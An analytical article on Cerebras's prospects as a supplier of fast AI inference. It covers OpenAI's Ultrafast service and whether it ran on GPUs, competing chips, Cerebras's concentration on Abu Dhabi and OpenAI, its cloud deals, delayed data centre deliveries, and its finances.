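GPUs produce tokens cheaply because one read of the model's weights can serve many users. An operator can increase speed by serving fewer users in each batch, at a higher cost per token. Each step then finishes sooner because the GPU does less arithmetic and reads less of users' text. Each user also gets a larger share of the memory, which helps with long conversations.

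A GPU operator can speed up answers by serving fewer users at once, but the same machines then produce fewer tokens in total. Suppose a group of GPUs gives 60 users 50 tokens a second each, or 3,000 altogether. If the operator serves only four users at 150 tokens a second each, the total falls to 600. Those users get answers three times as fast, but each token costs five times as much to produce. These numbers are made up, but Anthropic's fast mode for Claude likewise raised the price by much more than the speed.

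OpenAI could do this without a new kind of machine. It could run a fast service on some of its GPUs during working hours and return them to cheap bulk work at night, for which Cerebras's wafers are a poor choice.

*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 10 August 2026) examined how fast Nvidia GPUs could run with TileRT, software that serves a single request at a time and uses separate programs for prefill and decode. The article, republished in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), also said that OpenAI was evaluating both Cerebras and Nvidia's Groq chips for premium fast services. OpenAI had already committed more than $20 billion to Cerebras by then.

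Small batches raise speed only up to a point, because the GPUs still lose time exchanging results in every layer. Xie and colleagues put Blackwell's practical speed at 100 tokens a second and its maximum at 200. Vera Rubin should be faster, since each of its GPUs has 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, compared with 8 for a B200. If speed rose in proportion to bandwidth, those figures would become 275 and 550. This estimate is optimistic, since faster memory does not shorten the exchanges between GPUs, but 550 is not very far below 750 tokens a second.

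### The Ultrafast episode

OpenAI first used the name Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody disputes that this version ran on Cerebras chips. In its June post announcing the model, OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras at 750 tokens a second. In *The Sol Also Rises*, mtslive found this surprising, partly because the model was presumably built on the same base as GPT-5.5. When the preview opened in August, Cerebras said the model kept the same weights, precision and context settings as on OpenAI's standard service. Xie and colleagues had expected OpenAI to reduce the length of text the model accepted, but the unchanged context settings mean it did not.

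On 29 September, SemiAnalysis said that the Ultrafast mode of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on Nvidia GPUs at low batch size, not on Cerebras chips. Cerebras's shares fell. Sam Altman defended the partnership with Cerebras on 2 October but did not say which hardware ran the new mode. Nothing published since appears to settle the question.

SemiAnalysis deserves to be taken seriously because its staff know OpenAI's hardware unusually well. OpenAI had invited them into its laboratories that summer to test a chip of its own. But their expectation about text lengths in August seems to have been wrong, so they do not always know how OpenAI sets up a service. Altman's statement is weak evidence in their favour. If GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast had been running on Cerebras, he could have ended the argument by naming the hardware, which OpenAI had willingly done seven weeks earlier. However, OpenAI buys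 from several rival suppliers, which gives it reasons not to disclose which one serves which product.

If SemiAnalysis was right, OpenAI may have used GPUs because it didn't have enough wafers. A shortage would fit with its decision to open the GPT-5.6 preview only to selected customers. GPT-6.1 Sol might also have been too large for the wafers available, or OpenAI might not have finished adapting it to them. None of these explanations would mean that GPUs had caught up. The worst explanation for Cerebras would be that OpenAI could have used its chips but chose GPUs because they were fast enough and cost less.

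The take-or-pay contract makes that last explanation somewhat less likely, since OpenAI would have little reason to leave wafers idle and use GPUs for the same job. But OpenAI may have been using all its wafers for GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Codex-Spark.

Outsiders also lack most of the numbers needed to measure how much of its lead Cerebras had lost. A model can run at different speeds under the same product name, so they would have to know how fast GPT-6.1 Sol runs on each kind of chip, which GPUs OpenAI used, and how many users shared them.

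Still, the episode weakens one of the better arguments for Cerebras, that OpenAI had put a leading model on Cerebras chips and would presumably do the same with the next. Customers who pay for Ultrafast are buying speed, and OpenAI can change the hardware without asking them. To stay in the fastest tier, Cerebras has to beat GPUs that OpenAI has also set up for speed, and its lead over those GPUs is much smaller than its lead over standard services.

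### OpenAI's other suppliers

The Cerebras order looks small beside OpenAI's other commitments. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists OpenAI's commitment to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, eight times what it has firmly ordered from Cerebras. In autumn 2025 OpenAI also announced plans for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom. The Nvidia plan was a letter of intent, and both plans may have changed since.

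| Supplier | Capacity announced | Cerebras's 750 megawatts as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (2025 letter of intent) | 10 gigawatts | 7.5% |
| Broadcom (2025 plan) | 10 gigawatts | 7.5% |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | 12.5% |

Cerebras would supply about 3% of the total if all these plans went ahead. This is compatible with Reuters's February report that OpenAI wanted faster hardware for about 10% of its inference. If 750 megawatts were that tenth, OpenAI would need 7.5 gigawatts for all its inference, leaving the rest for training. Cerebras's share of the tokens would probably be smaller than its share of the power, because OpenAI gets more tokens from GPUs at the same cost.

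The Broadcom plan may be the most dangerous for Cerebras. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip it had designed with Broadcom's help, and in August it let SemiAnalysis see the chip running. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that, on several open models, it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. The chip's design team went from its first hires to a finished design in about 16 months. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reported that Jalapeño produced up to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's chip, with a delay up to 3.6 times shorter.

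Jalapeño is also quick for a single user. It passed 700 tokens a second on DeepSeek R1, a large open model, when serving one request, and reached about 1,400 on the smaller GPT-OSS. The tests used neither speculative decoding nor a separate chip for prefill, so OpenAI may be able to make Jalapeño faster. SemiAnalysis warned that OpenAI had supplied all the figures. SemiAnalysis staff watched the tests in the laboratory but did not run their own full set, which includes a newer test based on agents' work.

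Serving one request at a time is the most expensive way to run any chip, so OpenAI could not offer 700 tokens a second widely at an ordinary price. But that speed is close to the 750 that Cerebras delivers on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it comes from a chip that OpenAI designed for every kind of inference. OpenAI will have to weigh this when it decides whether to take up its option on another 1.25 gigawatts from Cerebras. By then it may have a fast chip of its own, and Broadcom would be the only outside company whose profit is included in the price.

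### Google, Amazon and the rest

Google has designed its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for about a decade. It trains its Gemini models on them and rents them to others. Peake reports that Anthropic has agreed to use up to a million TPUs and also runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic is the kind of customer that could use Cerebras, because it has a large coding business and a fast mode that people pay extra for, but it has already chosen Google's and Amazon's chips as alternatives to Nvidia's.

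These chips compete mainly on cost. On 27 November, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) reported in *AWS Challenger* that both Trainium3 and TPUs matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 systems on the cost of producing a token. Vera Rubin is replacing the GB300 generation, so Nvidia may recover the lead. Trainium3's low cost helps Cerebras, whose planned joint service with Amazon uses the chip to handle prompts. But as ordinary tokens get cheaper, fast ones look more expensive by comparison.

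A few smaller companies, such as SambaNova, also sell chips for fast inference. None has an order comparable to the one from OpenAI.

### The difference in size

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. Its data centre business, which includes its AI chips, brought in $107.6 billion of that, or about 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Cerebras reported core revenue of $230.9 million for its own third quarter (Wheatley, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026), less than Nvidia's data centre business takes in every five hours.

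Cerebras is also growing more slowly than Nvidia. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, its core revenue rose by 70%, while Nvidia's data centre revenue rose by 110%. Nvidia's data centre business grew from about 375 times the size of Cerebras to about 465 times. Cerebras expects most of the revenue from OpenAI's order to come later, so the ratio may well fall.

Nvidia's exact share of the AI chip market is hard to determine because Google and Amazon mostly put their chips in their own data centres and sell computing time, so those chips do not appear in sales totals. Companies with their own chips still buy heavily from Nvidia. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of its data centre revenue in the quarter, and Google's cloud was among the first to receive Vera Rubin.

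Nvidia's size also helps it secure supplies. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter, according to secwatch.observer. That increase was more than four times Cerebras's $26 billion backlog.

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang, who made the Groq deal, had resigned as chief executive and left the board. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is running the company for now. EconoTimes' *Nvidia board rules out Huang return and searches for new CEO* (2026) reported on 18 November that Huang had offered to come back, but that the chair of the board, Harvey Jones, said he would not be reinstated. Kress said Nvidia's product plans were on track, but a permanent successor could still put more or less money into Groq's line of chips, which remains a very small part of Nvidia's sales.

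Nvidia's success has also left Cerebras an opening that has little to do with speed. Andrew Feldman told analysts in November that "long lead times in GPUs and more expense" were creating opportunities for Cerebras, particularly in hardware sales. A buyer who cannot get GPUs for months may accept unfamiliar software to get hardware sooner. Wheatley pointed out that much of Cerebras's backlog belongs to OpenAI, which implies that other customers don't have to wait as long.

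## How far the customer base has widened

Customers in Abu Dhabi supplied 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the difference is due to OpenAI, which supplied 34% that quarter. Revenue from all other customers doubled from a year earlier, but from a low base. Cerebras signed agreements with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft in 2026 but does not expect revenue from them until 2027.

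### The two Abu Dhabi customers

In 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) replaced G42 as Cerebras's main customer. MBZUAI accounted for 62% of revenue and G42 for 24%. Together they spent about $439 million, far more than G42 alone had spent the year before.

The switch happened within 2025. Cerebras' first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), identifies its two largest buyers only as Customer A and Customer B. Customer A's share of unpaid bills at the end of 2025 matches MBZUAI's in the prospectus, so Customer A appears to be MBZUAI and Customer B is almost certainly G42. If so, G42 fell from 64% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 11% a year later, while MBZUAI rose from 24% to 63%.

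Cerebras told investors that the two institutions are "related parties with respect to each other" under ASC 850, a US accounting standard. Under that standard, organisations are related if one can control or significantly influence the other, or if a third party can do so to both. Cerebras does not explain in its risk factors which of these applies. MicroVentures, an investment platform, connects both institutions to the United Arab Emirates' strategy for sovereign AI, meaning AI systems that a country develops and controls itself.

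It makes sense to count them as one customer, because a single decision, such as a change in the Emirates' AI strategy or tighter US export rules, could stop both from buying. MBZUAI also owed 78% of Cerebras's unpaid customer bills at the end of 2025, so a late payment from that one university could have delayed much of the cash Cerebras was expecting.

### Where the growth came from

In the third quarter of 2026, MBZUAI supplied 38% of Cerebras's reported revenue, OpenAI 34% and G42 7%. Reported revenue was about $210 million, somewhat below core revenue. Revenue a year earlier was $135.7 million, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

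| Customer | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBZUAI and G42 | $114 million (84%) | $95 million (45%) | −$19 million |
| OpenAI | None | $71 million (34%) | +$71 million |
| Everyone else | $22 million (16%) | $44 million (21%) | +$22 million |
| Total | $136 million | $210 million | +$74 million |

OpenAI's new spending nearly equaled Cerebras's total revenue growth over the year. Increased spending by other customers roughly offset the decline from Abu Dhabi. Cerebras's largest customer supplied a smaller share of revenue than in 2025, but Abu Dhabi and OpenAI together still supplied 79%.

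OpenAI's share includes some money that Cerebras passes on. Bob Komin, the chief financial officer, said in June that OpenAI reimburses data centre costs with a 3% markup, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). Those payments came to $14.5 million in the second quarter.

The decline from Abu Dhabi does not necessarily mean demand there has weakened. Komin also said he expected hardware sales to fall for a few quarters, because Cerebras was putting most of its new machines into its own cloud to fill its large contracts. It was also renting some systems back from a customer that had bought them. Komin did not name the customer, but G42 and MBZUAI are the obvious candidates, since they had bought most of what Cerebras sold. If it was either of them, Cerebras may be serving OpenAI partly on machines owned by an Abu Dhabi customer.

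The 10-Q figures imply that the other customers spent about $12 million in the first quarter of 2025 and, after subtracting OpenAI's $16.9 million, about $33 million in the first quarter of 2026. At half-yearly intervals, their spending rose steadily from $12 million to $22 million, $33 million and $44 million, or by around $11 million each time. These figures rely on rounded percentages, so each could be off by a million or two.

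At the latest rate, these customers would spend $176 million a year. That is more than twice Cerebras's revenue in 2023, but less than a fifth of the $940 million to $960 million of core revenue the company expects for 2026.

Very little of this money seems to come from Europe. Cerebras billed $123.2 million to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the first quarter of 2026, and about $122 million of its revenue came from MBZUAI. If Cerebras bills the university in Abu Dhabi, its other customers in the three regions spent perhaps $1 million or $2 million in total.

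Tom's Hardware described Cerebras's customers outside Abu Dhabi in 2025 as a fragmented group of smaller companies, government bodies and cloud users. Losing any one of them would do little damage. But cloud customers usually pay by use or sign fairly short contracts, and many are start-ups that, as Cerebras warned in its prospectus, "may not succeed". Their commitments are much less firm than OpenAI's, which runs for several years.

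### Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft

The agreements with the big cloud companies could change these proportions, because each company could buy more in a quarter than all of Cerebras's smaller customers combined. Cerebras has disclosed a lot about its agreement with AWS but very little about the other two.

| Customer | Signed | Known commitment | Expected start | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
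| AWS | Term sheet in March 2026, full agreement in June | A first multi-year lease of Cerebras systems | Service in the first quarter of 2027 | Size and price of the lease |
| Oracle | October 2026 | None published | Service in 2027 | Value and capacity |
| Microsoft | October 2026 | None published | Revenue in the first quarter of 2027 | Value, capacity and what it will buy |

#### AWS

The March term sheet already bound both companies on the most important points. AWS had to take the initial lease, and Cerebras had to honour agreed prices, make a minimum capacity available and observe exclusivity terms. The minimum is what Cerebras promised to supply, so it does not show how much AWS will buy. Andrew Feldman told analysts on 23 June that the companies had completed the definitive agreement that week.

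Cerebras also promised AWS a warrant for up to 2,696,678 non-voting shares at $100 each. AWS earns them mainly by buying "in volumes substantially beyond the initial lease". At the offering price of $185, the whole warrant would be worth about $229 million after AWS paid for the shares. OpenAI's would be worth $6.19 billion, or 27 times as much. AWS profits from its warrant only if the share price is above $100, whereas OpenAI profits at virtually any price because it pays almost nothing for its shares.

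A third customer may have a similar incentive. Cerebras deducted $2.1 million from its first-quarter revenue for customer warrants, but only $0.8 million of that related to OpenAI, and AWS was not yet bringing in revenue. The other customer is most likely G42, which already held non-voting shares, though Cerebras did not name the customer in its 10-Q.

In August, Feldman said the backlog included nothing from AWS or any other large cloud company, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026). This is surprising because the AWS agreement includes a binding lease. The lease may be small, or it may be excluded regardless of size because US accounting rules treat lease income separately from income from most other contracts.

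Timothy Arcuri of UBS suggested on the same call that AWS could bring in $1 billion or more in 2027, which seems too high. Feldman expected the service to open on Bedrock in the first quarter, with the first revenue from large cloud companies around the middle of the year. To reach $1 billion, AWS would then have to spend at a rate of about $2 billion a year almost immediately. When Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked whether the companies would have to open the service before knowing how much demand there was, Feldman described the launch plans but did not forecast sales.

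#### Oracle and Microsoft

Sacra dates Cerebras's deal with Oracle to October. Microsoft signed that month too, but Cerebras did not announce the agreement until 12 November, with its third-quarter results. ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026), citing DataCenter Dynamics, reported that Feldman had promised more details in 2027. Cerebras had already been selling its inference service through Microsoft's online marketplace.

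Feldman told CNBC that he expected revenue from Microsoft in the first quarter of 2027. He had expected revenue from AWS to start later than that, although AWS signed its term sheet about seven months before Microsoft's deal. Perhaps Microsoft is buying something simpler than the AWS service, which needs two kinds of chip to work together. Cerebras has not said whether Microsoft will buy machines, rent capacity or resell the service.

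Wheatley wrote that the backlog's small rise, from about $25 billion to $26 billion, did little to settle concerns that the three cloud deals were small. The concern is reasonable, but the backlog is poor evidence for it because the $26 billion was the total at the end of September, and Microsoft signed in October. If Oracle also signed that month, its order would be missing too. The backlog at the end of December will be the first that could include both orders.

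It would also be useful to know whether Oracle and Microsoft received warrants, as OpenAI and AWS did. A full-price order from Microsoft for several hundred million dollars would be better evidence of the technology's value than the AWS agreement.

### Cognition, Lovable and other smaller customers

In its second-quarter results, Cerebras announced new agreements for cloud capacity with two AI coding companies, Cognition and Lovable. It also named the payments company Block, the design software company Figma, the research service AlphaSense and the drug maker GSK as customers. The security company CrowdStrike uses Cerebras to run language models that inspect a business's network traffic as it passes, which works only if the models are fast enough not to delay the traffic.

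Cerebras gave no contract values or lengths for any of them. Feldman said on the August call that the company had signed six deals worth more than $30 million in the quarter, but Zhitong Finance's translated transcript is unclear about whether he meant each deal or all six together. Six deals of more than $30 million each would total over $180 million, about as much as these smaller customers now spend in a year. If $30 million was the total, the average deal was worth $5 million.

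Komin mentioned several hardware deals in late stages of negotiation, which could bring orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars from new customers. Feldman expected newer cloud companies that rent out AI computing to become an important part of the business in 2027. He said many of them had started with only Nvidia's chips and were now looking for a second supplier. These were plans and negotiations in August, so the companies involved should not count as new customers until Cerebras announces orders.

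### Did OpenAI bring in the others?

When Arcuri asked about customer concentration on the August call, Feldman said people had complained in 2021 that Cerebras had only government customers, then that it had only one sovereign customer, and then that it had no large cloud company. Each time, he said, Cerebras used the momentum from one large customer to win the next. Komin said the company's large customers had provided validation and helped pay for new capacity.

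This is plausible, but both men were sellers describing their customers' motives. Feldman has also given reasons for the same deals that don't depend on OpenAI. In June he said AWS would make Cerebras available to businesses that wanted to run AI where they already stored their data. In November he said expensive GPUs and long waits for them were creating openings.

Many of the smaller customers started buying from Cerebras before OpenAI did. Asplund covered GSK as an early customer in 2024, and Cerebras was already selling to Cognition by December 2025. The agreements from the second quarter of 2026 may therefore be larger orders from existing customers. Cerebras said its ten largest customers of 2025 had increased their combined spending by about 80% within a year of first buying, so it could grow without finding new customers.

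The revenue figures do not show an OpenAI effect either. Spending by other customers grew by around $11 million every six months, both before and after the January announcement. But Cerebras was short of capacity throughout 2026, so the same figures could have resulted whether OpenAI's order attracted many new customers whom Cerebras could not yet serve or used up machines that others wanted.

The case that the OpenAI deal attracted other customers is stronger for the cloud companies, since AWS, Oracle and Microsoft all signed within ten months of the announcement. Timing alone cannot prove it, because Nvidia made its deal with Groq at the same time, which left cloud companies with fewer independent suppliers of fast chips. The three might have approached Cerebras in 2026 for that reason even if OpenAI had never placed an order.

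The three companies also hold most of OpenAI's large cloud contracts, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. By August, Cerebras had already adapted its hardware to run one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives Microsoft a reason to buy Cerebras systems, one that a cloud company with no connection to OpenAI would lack. If Microsoft placed its order for that reason, OpenAI helped Cerebras win it, and the order is weaker evidence of demand from the rest of the market.

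OpenAI's work with Cerebras probably did more to persuade large buyers than the contract did. In January, a cloud company could reasonably have doubted that Cerebras could run a leading model, but its running of GPT-5.6 Sol removed much of that doubt. Microsoft also signed in October, after SemiAnalysis had reported that OpenAI was using Nvidia GPUs for a newer fast mode. The report evidently did not deter Microsoft, though the negotiations may have been nearly finished by then.

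### What OpenAI's exclusivity may cost

OpenAI's contract bars Cerebras from some dealings with certain competitors, whose names are secret. Amazon, Microsoft and Cognition all signed with Cerebras after OpenAI did, even though Amazon and Microsoft develop their own AI models and Cognition sells coding tools that compete with OpenAI's Codex. The restriction therefore either leaves them out or covers only certain products.

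The OpenAI deal apparently does not stop Cerebras from running other developers' open models. In June Feldman demonstrated a Kimi model from Moonshot, a Chinese competitor of OpenAI, and said it finished in 21 seconds on Cerebras, compared with four minutes and 37 seconds on a GPU. Anyone can download such a model, so Cerebras does not need an agreement with its developer.

The most valuable customer Cerebras may have lost is Anthropic, which has a large coding business. It is less certain whether Cerebras has lost Meta. According to Sacra, Meta chose Cerebras to run its Llama models for outside developers before the OpenAI deal, and Cerebras has not said whether the OpenAI contract limits further work with Meta.

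AWS might offer a way around the restriction, because it sells Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, where it will also offer Cerebras's chips. If AWS can choose which models run on those chips, Claude could run on them without Cerebras selling to Anthropic. OpenAI had good reason to rule this out in its contract with Cerebras, but neither company has published the relevant terms.

The restriction probably has little effect on Cerebras for now. By August it had more than 600 megawatts of data centre capacity running or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027, and OpenAI is due about 500 megawatts by then. That would leave only about 100 megawatts for all other customers, not counting machines they install in their own buildings. Cerebras could not have served a second leading laboratory on OpenAI's scale during this period even if the contract had allowed it.

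The cost could be much higher around 2029 and 2030, when the first tranches of OpenAI's order end after three or four years. Cerebras warned in its prospectus that OpenAI might not renew and that it might be unable to fill the capacity with other work. The other leading laboratories are among the few companies that could take over hundreds of megawatts at short notice, but Cerebras has not disclosed whether it would be free to sell to them by then.

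## Whether Cerebras can deliver the capacity and OpenAI can pay for it

Cerebras is behind schedule with the first capacity it owes OpenAI. It disclosed the delay on 12 November 2026 and has said delays could continue into parts of 2027. In early December, news broke that OpenAI's revenue was well short of its target. OpenAI must pay for capacity that arrives on time, even if it doesn't use it, but it can cancel capacity that is more than 90 days late. Late delivery could therefore release OpenAI from payments it might struggle to make.

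### What it takes to deliver a megawatt

Cerebras needs wafers from TSMC, factories that build them into machines, and data centres with enough power and cooling to run them. It has to pay for most of this before it receives OpenAI's fees.

Each wafer in a CS-3 draws 25 kilowatts, so a megawatt can run at most 40 of them, with parts worth about $18 million based on cost estimates that Xie and colleagues published in May. The newer CS-4 draws nearly twice as much power per wafer, so a megawatt can run fewer of them. The table assumes that parts cost $450,000 per wafer for both machines.

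| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per wafer | 25 kW | 42 to 45 kW |
| Wafers per megawatt | 40 | 22 to 24 |
| Wafers for 750 megawatts | 30,000 | 17,000 to 18,000 |
| Parts for 750 megawatts | $13.5 billion | $7.5 billion to $8.1 billion |

These are upper limits, because cooling and other equipment also need power.

OpenAI's order is set in megawatts rather than a number of machines, so Cerebras could fill it with far fewer wafers by switching to the CS-4. OpenAI would lose no computing speed, since each CS-4 wafer runs at twice the clock rate. But it would get at least 40% less memory per megawatt, and memory is what limits large models on Cerebras chips. Cerebras has not disclosed how much say OpenAI has over which machine it receives.

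#### Wafers and factories

In May, Xie and colleagues wrote that by 2028 Cerebras would have to ship about ten times as many servers as it had in its whole history. Wafers are probably not the main obstacle. Nearly every wafer TSMC makes for Cerebras ends up in a working machine, and 30,000 of them would cost only about $600 million. Cerebras warned in 2024 that it had no long-term commitment from TSMC, but by August 2026 it said it had secured the wafers it needed for continued growth.

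Cerebras also told investors that it avoids three things that are in short supply: HBM, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and CoWoS, the packaging method that joins processors to HBM. This is true, but the memory shortage still affects Cerebras. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate for a CS-3's parts from $350,000 to $450,000 because the memory in its accompanying server had become more expensive. Across 30,000 systems, that increase would total $3 billion. Cerebras also depends on Vicor for the custom parts that feed power to the wafer, which it could not quickly replace with standard ones.

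Cerebras used to assemble its machines itself, but it has since added production lines at three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS. It plans to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during 2026. By August, capacity was four times what it had been in the first half of 2025, according to the call transcript published by Zhitong Finance, which left much of the planned increase still to come. Bob Komin, the finance chief, said Cerebras had already contracted for enough factory space to triple or quadruple capacity again in 2027.

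Cerebras has not said how many machines any of these multiples represent. Delivering 250 megawatts a year to OpenAI alone would take up to 10,000 CS-3s or 6,000 CS-4 wafers a year. The factories will also have to change products as they expand, because Cerebras plans to launch the CS-5 in the second half of 2027. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, promised in August that total output per system would rise more than twentyfold within 18 months, but Cerebras has not yet demonstrated anything close to that increase.

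### Contracted capacity and working capacity

The latest figure for data centre capacity, 600 megawatts, dates from August and includes sites that developers had only promised to finish by the end of 2027. Cerebras did not say how much of it was running, and only working capacity counts towards OpenAI's order or earns fees.

Cerebras's revenue suggests that OpenAI was paying for an average of roughly 32 to 43 megawatts in the third quarter. OpenAI supplied about $71 million of that revenue, and at a total price of $20 billion, Cerebras earns between $1.7 million and $2.2 million per megawatt each quarter. Reimbursed data centre costs inflate the OpenAI revenue figure and the deduction for customer warrants lowers it, but those two amounts nearly cancelled out in Cerebras's cloud revenue in the second quarter.

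Cerebras's spending suggests a similar scale. It spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, enough to buy the parts for about 30 megawatts of CS-3s. Some of that money went to other things, and Cerebras already had machines from earlier years, so this is only a rough check.

If CNBC was right that Cerebras owes OpenAI 250 megawatts in 2026, Cerebras was supplying between an eighth and a sixth of that in the third quarter. Much of the rest may not have been due until the end of the year, but to meet that deadline Cerebras would have had to install several times the capacity it was already supplying to OpenAI in three months.

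Cerebras is due to deliver about 500 megawatts to OpenAI by the end of 2027, out of 600 megawatts of contracted capacity. If developers finished just over a sixth of that capacity late, Cerebras would fall short even if it gave OpenAI all the rest. It would also need at least another 150 megawatts to complete the order in 2028.

### The missed delivery dates

Cerebras has to deliver OpenAI's capacity in tranches, each with its own date. If Cerebras doesn't fix an unexcused shortfall in a tranche within 30 days, OpenAI starts accruing service credits against its fees. After 90 days, either company can cancel the late tranche.

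Service credits began to accrue on 1 October, before any adjustment for delays the agreement excuses. Cerebras expects less than 5% of OpenAI's total committed capacity to be open to cancellation in 2026. That is under 37.5 megawatts, or about $1 billion of a $20 billion order.

The 5% figure is less reassuring than it seems because it covers little of the schedule. If both periods run from the delivery date, Cerebras missed its first date around the start of September, and that capacity became open to cancellation around the end of November. By 31 December, only capacity that was due by about 2 October can be 90 days late. Anything Cerebras fails to deliver in the last three months of the year will become open to cancellation in 2027, when Cerebras expects further delays.

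Cerebras might still reduce the credits by showing that some of the delay was excusable. It has not disclosed how large the credits are per megawatt. Both companies have the right to cancel, so Cerebras could abandon a tranche it saw no prospect of delivering soon, although it would give up years of revenue.

In August Komin expected margins to improve significantly in the fourth quarter, as new data centres filled with Cerebras's own machines came into use. In November he forecast that cloud revenue would be flat that quarter, which implies that little new capacity will start earning money before the end of the year.

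OpenAI has a good reason not to cancel a tranche yet. It limited access to its fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol because it was short of capacity, and cancelling would leave it with even less. It might prefer to collect the credits and wait.

### Why the data centres are late

Feldman blamed the delay on difficulty getting land and power. In a news flash on 13 November, Sina Finance (2026) reported that he blamed delays in contracts for data centre capacity. That could mean developers were late finishing buildings, or that Cerebras was late signing for them, which would be more clearly its own fault.

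The dates suggest that late signing was at least part of the problem. Feldman said in August that Cerebras had secured its 600 megawatts over the previous seven months, so it found most of its space after signing with OpenAI. He admitted that the company was still learning how to build data centres at the end of 2025, but said it had since become good at it. He said this less than three weeks before Cerebras apparently missed its first delivery date.

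Still, reasonable evidence suggests that buildings are a bigger problem than chips. In June, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) reported that a shortage of data centre space was already reducing Cerebras's margins. To serve customers sooner, Cerebras was renting back machines it had sold, which Quartz (2026) reported would cut its cloud margin by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of the year. Komin said in August that some customers who buy Cerebras hardware were also having trouble getting their own data centres ready, whereas a shortage of machines alone would have left them waiting for deliveries.

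Feldman went further at a conference on 7 December, saying, "I'm not aware of any data center project that's running on time" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Shouldn’t be allowed to talk in public’*). He described shortages of turbines and electrical switches, and said projects in Wyoming were flying in electricians from Denver. Naveen Rao, who runs another chip start-up, added that a finished building might not get power when its owner turned on the switch. Feldman has an interest in describing the delay as everyone's problem, but these shortages would affect Cerebras however good its chips are.

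The cooling that Cerebras's machines need makes it harder to find space for them. A CS-3 needs about 4 litres of coolant a minute for every kilowatt, nearly three times as much as the Nvidia system that most cooling equipment is designed for. An operator installing CS-3s in a building planned for GPUs has to fit larger pumps and pipes, as well as chillers that the GPUs might not have needed for much of the year. Xie and colleagues expected the CS-4 to need about as much coolant per kilowatt as Nvidia's system. If it does, Cerebras will be able to use many more buildings without expensive changes.

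Cerebras has one advantage over companies that train models, because it can spread inference over many small sites. In August, Feldman listed data centres running or under contract in these places:

- **United States:** Alabama, Dallas, Denver, Minneapolis, Santa Clara and Stockton
- **Canada:** Manitoba, Montreal, Saskatchewan and Toronto
- **Europe:** Finland, France and Norway

That averages about 46 megawatts per site. A delay at one site would affect only a small part of the total, but Cerebras has to secure power, cooling and builders for each. The chiller plant at its Oklahoma City data centre, which was not on Feldman's list, can remove about 21 megawatts of heat. The OpenAI order alone would need about 35 plants of that size.

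Local opposition has stopped or slowed data centres elsewhere in the United States, but there is no sign that it caused Cerebras's missed dates. Feldman's only example from his own projects was a data centre in a small Texas town, where Cerebras will be the tenant. He said he offered to tell the builder to stop if the town objected, and the mayor replied that of course the town wanted the project. Feldman then asked the builder to give the local high school a football field and pay its power bill for ten years. This is Feldman's own account, which he gave to show that builders could win towns over with simple gestures.

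### Whether other companies' chips can help

On 1 December, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multi-year partnership. According to Prior (2026), in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*, Nvidia's GB300 racks will process prompts, Cerebras's CS-3 systems will generate answers, and Nvidia's Dynamo software will coordinate the two. Cerebras already had similar arrangements with Amazon and AMD, but Nvidia was its main competitor. Prior suggested that Nvidia would rather supply half the hardware for an AI agent than lose the whole job to a rival.

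The partnership could ease the shortage of buildings. Many companies already run Nvidia GPUs in data centres with power, and Feldman argued in August that these operators could get more from their GPUs by adding Cerebras machines. Cerebras would then be selling hardware to customers who already had a building and power, the hardest things to secure, although they would still have to provide more and colder water for a CS-3.

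It is less clear how sharing the work would help with the OpenAI order. Feldman said in August that it would let Cerebras meet more of its obligations from limited data centre space, because each machine would produce more tokens. But Cerebras owes OpenAI capacity measured in megawatts, so if it has delivered only 40, getting five times as many tokens from them would please OpenAI but would not make up the shortfall. Quinn Bolton of the investment bank Needham asked whether Cerebras could earn extra revenue by using AMD's racks to serve OpenAI. Feldman said the combination made each system more profitable, but would not discuss how the OpenAI contract treated it.

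### Whether Cerebras has enough money

Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, including $685 million restricted to specific purposes. Most of the money came from its share offering in May. It also has a five-year credit line of up to $850 million from a group of banks, which it intended to use to acquire data centres faster. It had not drawn on the line by August.

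This is probably enough to build the machines for OpenAI's firm order, particularly if most of them are CS-4s. The parts would cost up to $8.1 billion with the CS-4, and Cerebras will receive fees from the early tranches while it builds the later ones. With only CS-3s, the parts could cost up to $13.5 billion, and Cerebras would depend much more on those fees arriving on time.

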